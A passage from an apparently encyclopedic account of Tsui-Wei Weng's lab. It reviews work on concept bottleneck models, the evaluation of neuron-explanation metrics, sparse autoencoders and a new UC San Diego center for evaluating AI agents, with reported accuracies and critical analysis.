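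With an ordinary ResNet-50, this method reached 73.9% on ImageNet, compared with 67.5% for a label-free CBM built on CLIP's version of ResNet-50. The best result was 86.4%, though most of the improvement came from a stronger starting network, which scored 87.5% by itself. Sammani and colleagues used about 20,000 words and gave each one a weight for every class. By the reasoning in the VLG-CBM paper, high accuracy with so many concepts is little evidence that the words explain the decision.

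De Santis and colleagues dropped CLIP and kept explanations short. Their method, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the network being explained. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds candidate concepts by breaking the first network's features into parts, only a few of which are active at a time. GPT-4.1 names each concept from example images, then marks whether it is present in each of about 1,000 images. A concept layer learns from those labels. For ImageNet, this cost about $420 in model fees.

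They compared models at a setting where five concepts, on average, account for 95% of the contributions to a class's score. On ImageNet, M-CBM reached 72.18% accuracy and the label-free CBM reached 62.20%. On CUB, M-CBM reached 73.70%, VLG-CBM with the corrected labelling reached 69.12%, and the label-free CBM reached 58.08%. They did not run the corrected VLG-CBM on ImageNet because it would have needed around 300 days of GPU time.

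M-CBM is the better-supported design, but it has not eliminated leakage. It still did much better than chance when its concepts were random words, and with ten or more concepts per decision, real concept names had little advantage over random words. Weng's lab has continued to use CLIP. Its *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model built on CLIP that is about as accurate as VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5. The model stays within five points of CLIP at finding images from text, but it correctly identified only 36.3% of CUB's birds without training on them, compared with 62.3% for CLIP.

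### Robustness research in the same years

The lab kept working on robustness when it took up interpretability. Weng's homepage groups selected papers by theme, and for 2022 to 2024 it lists nine on interpretability and six on robustness. In 2022 there were two on robustness and none on interpretability. There were four on interpretability and one on robustness in 2023, then five and three in 2024. These are publication years, so CLIP-Dissect counts towards 2023. Three more papers from the full list bring the totals to ten on interpretability and eight on robustness. The online bibliography *Tsui-Wei Weng*, which includes preprints, lists another robustness paper from 2022, on training networks to be both accurate and robust.

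The balance of the lab's new work therefore shifted toward interpretability, mostly because it added interpretability papers rather than dropping robustness ones.

Some of the robustness papers continued the work on reinforcement learning. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) dealt with smoothed agents, which add random noise to their observations so that a small malicious change affects their actions less. A 2023 paper looked at attacks on teams of cooperating agents.

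Two other papers, from 2022 and 2024, were about conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Adversarial examples can break this guarantee. The 2022 paper introduced a version that keeps the guarantee under attack, and the 2024 paper made it more efficient. These guarantees differ in kind from CROWN's certificates, but both prove something about how a model behaves under attack.

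The two themes also overlap, so any count is approximate. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023), Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng attacked the explanations, and Weng lists the paper under interpretability. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), by Akshay Kulkarni and Weng, used interpretability to defend networks against attack, and Weng lists it under robustness.

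Weng's spring course on trustworthy machine learning at HDSI, *DSC291* (2023), had one part on robustness and one on interpretability. The first covered attacks, verification and defence. The second covered ways to explain trained networks, such as CLIP-Dissect, and models that are interpretable by design, such as CBMs. Kulkarni was the teaching assistant.

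## Testing explanations, language models and AI agents, 2024 to 2026

CLIP-Dissect can label thousands of hidden neurons in minutes, but it is hard to tell how many of the labels are right. In 2022, Oikarinen and Weng checked a label by judging whether it fit the images that activated the neuron most. A group in Berlin and Potsdam began working on stricter tests in 2024, followed by Weng's students.

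### An outside benchmark

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tested neuron explanations with artificial images. If a method labels a neuron "submarine", a text-to-image program generates a set of submarine pictures. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs. If the label is right, the submarines should activate the neuron much more strongly than the photographs do.

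The benchmark gives two scores. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control image does, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. MAD is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the generated and control images, measured in standard deviations of the control activations. Kopf and colleagues first tested both scores on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. In four networks, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49.

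CoSy then compared three methods on 50 hidden neurons from a late layer in each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's average AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which picks from the labels of an existing dataset, ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, and MILAN from 0.44 to 0.65. INVERT had a higher AUC than CLIP-Dissect on four networks, but it has an advantage on that score because it chooses labels by maximising AUC. CLIP-Dissect had a higher MAD than INVERT on five of the six. CLIP-Dissect did well even though three of CoSy's six authors had helped create INVERT, a competing method.

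MILAN scored low partly because of a limitation in the benchmark, which relies on a text-to-image program that can't reliably draw labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", and MILAN often produced such labels. In a separate test on ResNet-18, all the methods did worse on neurons in the earlier layers, which tend to respond to simple patterns, but CLIP-Dissect and INVERT stayed well ahead of the others.

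### Checking the scores themselves

CoSy can still give a wrong label a high score. If a neuron responds to all cats but a method labels it "black cat", every generated image of a black cat activates the neuron, and the control photographs include too few other cats to lower the score much.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) looked for flaws of this kind in 18 scoring metrics. Their framework, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reduces almost any evaluation to two lists with one entry per input. One list records how strongly the neuron activates, and the other records whether the concept is present. Each metric is a formula for comparing the two lists.

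Their example has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". Recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept. Precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of images that both contain the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

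| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correct label is "pet". Recall scores "animal", which is too general, as high as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog", which is too specific, so only IoU ranks "pet" above both.

The two sanity checks turn this into a general procedure. The missing labels test randomly deletes about half of the correct concept's labels. The extra labels test adds random labels until there are about twice as many. Both changes make the description worse, so a metric's score should fall. To pass, its score had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real networks and on simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly.

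Five metrics passed: IoU, the F1-score (combining precision and recall), ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Recall failed the extra labels test completely because extra labels never lowered it. Both CoSy scores failed the missing labels test, where, on real neurons, the AUC version fell in only 53% of cases and the MAD version in 60%. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which neuron and concept agree, failed both tests.

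Rare concepts cause most of the failures. For example, if a neuron activates on 10 of 100,000 images and a concept is present in exactly those 10, adding ten false labels lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.99% but cuts IoU from 1 to 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on neurons whose roles are known, measuring how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.877 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867. The CoSy metrics scored 0.757 and 0.695. The researchers described passing the sanity checks as necessary but not sufficient, and warned that cosine similarity, which passes them, is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

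These results weaken the evidence for the lab's own tool, CLIP-Dissect. The framework classes the tool's human evaluation as a variant of recall, because it used only highly activating images. The 65.5% of descriptions that Oikarinen and Weng had judged a good match could therefore include many that were too general. CLIP-Dissect also scored well on CoSy, but its labels could have done so while being too specific. Its large lead over MILAN is probably still meaningful, but neither test shows how often its labels have the right scope.

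### Guarantees for explanations

Even a sound metric depends on the images used to calculate it. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) asked how far a label chosen using one set of images can be trusted on other images. They treated labelling a neuron as the reverse of training a network, since labelling searches for a concept that matches a fixed neuron, while training searches for a network that matches a fixed concept. This let them adapt results from learning theory about how well performance on a sample predicts performance on new data.

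Let s(c) be the true similarity between the neuron and concept c, over the whole population of images rather than the sample. If ĉ is the concept that scores best on the sample and c* is the one that is truly best, then with probability at least 1 − δ

s(ĉ) ≥ s(c*) − 2r

where r limits the sampling error. When accuracy is the measure of similarity,

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

for n images and a list of |C| concepts. With 10,000 images, 20,000 words and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.026. The chosen word's true accuracy is then at most 0.052 below that of the best word, with 95% confidence. Four times as many images would halve the gap.

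The proof assumes a finite concept list and images drawn independently from the population of interest. It guarantees only that the label is close to the best one on the list. If nothing on the list describes the neuron, the best label may still be poor.

Accuracy has the smallest sampling error, but it is one of the two metrics that failed both sanity checks. If a neuron activates on 1% of images, a concept that is never present has an accuracy of 99%, so a guarantee of coming within five points of the best label is almost useless. IoU is more informative but needs more data, because only images where the neuron is active or the concept is present count towards n. With 600 such images out of the 10,000, the gap in the example grows from 0.052 to about 0.21.

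The second half of the paper covers stability, meaning whether a method gives the same label when the images change. A procedure called Bootstrap Explanation draws 100 new datasets from the original, each the same size as the original. It samples with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. The labelling method runs on each dataset, and the program counts how often the method chooses each concept. The program then adds concepts to a set, starting with the most frequent, until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

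Yan and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50. Network Dissection, the older method based on pixel labels, gave more stable and concrete results than CLIP-Dissect, possibly because it uses the position of objects in the image. CLIP-Dissect's results included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", though it found some concepts that Network Dissection missed.

The set also comes with a guarantee that it very likely contains the right concept if a single run rarely errs, because at least 95 runs would have to choose a wrong concept for the right one to be missing. The guarantee holds only if the right concept is on the list and beats every other concept by a fixed margin. Near-synonyms such as "dog" and "puppy" leave almost no margin, and a list of 20,000 common words has many of them.

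The proof also has two problems. The published formula appears to count the runs backwards, since its guarantee weakens as the set grows and reaches zero when the set covers all 100 runs. Correcting the count would fix this. The second problem is harder to fix, because the proof treats the runs as independent tests although they all reuse the same original images. If those images are unrepresentative, all 100 runs can produce the same error. The procedure is a useful measure of stability, but its stated probability deserves less confidence than the first guarantee.

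This paper applied the approach of the lab's robustness work to explanations. Its guarantees allow a stated chance of error, like those in the lab's work on conformal prediction. They are weaker than CROWN's certificates, which cover every allowed change to an input with no chance of error.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Until 2024, the lab had built its concept bottleneck models for images. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICLR in 2025, extended the design to text, with one version that classifies text and another that generates it.

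The classifier follows much the same steps as the label-free image model. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so their meanings can be compared, then scores every training text against every concept. The scoring took about 1.6 hours for the largest datasets, while labelling with a language model took 8.8 hours for only 1,000 texts per dataset.

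A correction step then sets a concept's score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class from the concept. A concept layer learns to reproduce the corrected scores, and a sparse final layer uses them to choose a class. The four test datasets were film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news stories and encyclopedia entries.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
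| Without correction | 90.12% | 93.12% | 90.09% | 98.31% |
| With correction | 94.07% | 98.06% | 94.53% | 99.28% |
| Earlier concept-based methods | 92.70% | 95.34% | 89.72% | 98.43% |
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.62% | 97.78% | 95.08% | 99.17% |

The corrected model's accuracy was within about half a point of that of RoBERTa, a standard language model trained directly on each task. But the correction uses each text's correct class to produce its concept labels. In training, "overpriced" can score above zero only for reviews already marked negative, even if a happy customer also complains about the price. De Santis and colleagues later found a very similar flaw in VLG-CBM, where learning a concept was almost the same as learning the class. Without the correction, the model was less accurate than the earlier methods on three of the four datasets, even though cost had limited those methods to 1,000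 labelled texts each. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons through its named concepts.

Sun and colleagues also asked people to rate how well each concept matched the texts that activated its neuron most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the earlier methods. People again saw only highly activating examples, so the ratings can't show whether a concept is too general.

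In a more direct experiment, the researchers switched off the neuron for "overpriced" in the Yelp model, and its classification of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. According to a separate language model, 79% of these reviews complained about high prices. The neuron had therefore learned a concept close to its name, and a user could remove its influence without retraining the model.

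Writing text is harder, because a short list of concepts can't hold everything needed to choose the next word. The text-writing version, built on Meta's Llama 3 8B, therefore adds a group of unnamed neurons alongside the named concept neurons. The model could then rely on the unnamed neurons and ignore the named ones. To prevent this, a small classifier is trained to recover the concepts from the unnamed neurons, while those neurons are trained to make it fail. If training succeeds, information about the concepts has to pass through the named neurons.

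The researchers tested this by setting one concept neuron, such as "sports", to a high value and checking whether the model wrote about sports. It produced the chosen type of text in 76% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset. Without the opposing classifier, the range was 21% to 69%. The model's text was somewhat less fluent, with worse perplexity than an ordinary fine-tuned Llama's on three of the four datasets. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better. On Yelp, the model scored 13.03 against Llama's 6.62, though Sun and colleagues noted that incoherent text can score around 500.

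They also built a chatbot with four named neurons, two that detect whether a request is harmless or harmful and two that control the type of reply. It classified 99.96% of test requests correctly and followed the setting of the control neurons 91% of the time. The text-writing models are still only partly interpretable, because their concepts were limited to the datasets' labels, at most 14 per model, and the unnamed neurons carried everything else. The lab has also studied jailbreaks, attempts to bypass a language model's safety training.

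### Adding concepts to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which M-CBM also uses, find concepts without a list made in advance. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Kulkarni, Weng and four researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory examined a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 neurons, trained on the image-processing half of CLIP.

They used CLIP-Dissect to label each neuron, and its similarity score to measure how interpretable the neuron was. To measure steerability, they gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and set one neuron to a high value. They asked LLaVA for a one-word description and compared the answer with the neuron's label. Only 19% of neurons were above average on both measures. The autoencoder also lacked many concepts a user might want. It covered 96% of the 1,197 concepts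 in Broden, but only 28% of the 20,000 most common English words.

The team kept the 30,000 neurons with the highest combined scores, deleted the rest, and added new ones for user-requested concepts that the remaining neurons didn't cover. They used CLIP's scores to train the new neurons to respond to those concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues reported average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across three models.

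Most of the gain seems to come from deleting neurons, since removing the lowest scorers from any group raises its average. In the main LLaVA experiment, the average interpretability score rose from 0.154 for the original neurons to 0.238 for the retained ones, and adding the new neurons raised it only to 0.244. Steerability was 0.198 for the original neurons, 0.263 for the retained ones and 0.261 for the final mixture. The new neurons were useful mainly because they let users choose concepts and restored some of the information lost through the deletions.

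The team acknowledged that the interpretability measure also depends on CLIP-Dissect being right. They evaluated with a larger version of CLIP than they used for training, which helps a little. A separate measure of whether each neuron responds to one kind of image improved by only about 8% in the same experiment.

### Grants and awards

The evaluation-framework and language-model papers both acknowledge three National Science Foundation grants, numbered 2107189, 2313105 and 2430539. The first two digits of an NSF grant number are the fiscal year of the proposal, so these date from around 2021, 2023 and 2024. The papers also acknowledge a Hellman Fellowship, which supports early-career faculty at the University of California, an Nvidia academic grant and Intel's Rising Star Faculty Award, which Weng received in 2024. The acknowledgements don't match grants to specific work, so the list alone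 is poor evidence of the lab's direction.

The third NSF grant is better evidence because its full title, "Foundations of Trustworthy Deep Learning: Interpretable Neural Network models with Robustness Guarantees", makes interpretable networks the main subject and robustness a property they should have. According to UC San Diego, the project aims to build an automated system that explains a model's decisions through concepts in words, and to make errors easier to find and fix. In the university's announcement, Rajesh Gupta, then the school's interim dean, praised Weng's "analytical rigor and practical systems realization", but he was praising a colleague, and the announcement describes plans rather than results.

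### Evaluating AI agents

On October 28, 2026, the university announced a Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence. It will study AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with limited human direction. Fox reports in *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence* that the center starts with $1 million over three years, plus $250,000 in shared computing resources.

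The center is separate from Weng's lab and is run jointly by the School of Arts and Humanities and the Halıcıoğlu School of Data Science and Computing. Mikhail Belkin and the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen lead one of its two initial projects, on AI alignment and society. It will study whether increasingly capable systems still act as people intend, including when a system may outperform its evaluators. Weng leads the other, on evaluating agents, with Tauhidur Rahman and Haojian Jin of HDSI and Rose Yu of computer science. They plan to develop independent methods for measuring how reliably agents perform, and an open-source testbed for trying out those methods. The two projects share about $333,000 a year, which is modest for this much work.

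Weng had already added evaluation to her course on trustworthy machine learning by then. HDSI's spring 2026 outline for the course keeps the two approaches to interpretability she taught in 2023 and lists a third topic, "Evaluations".
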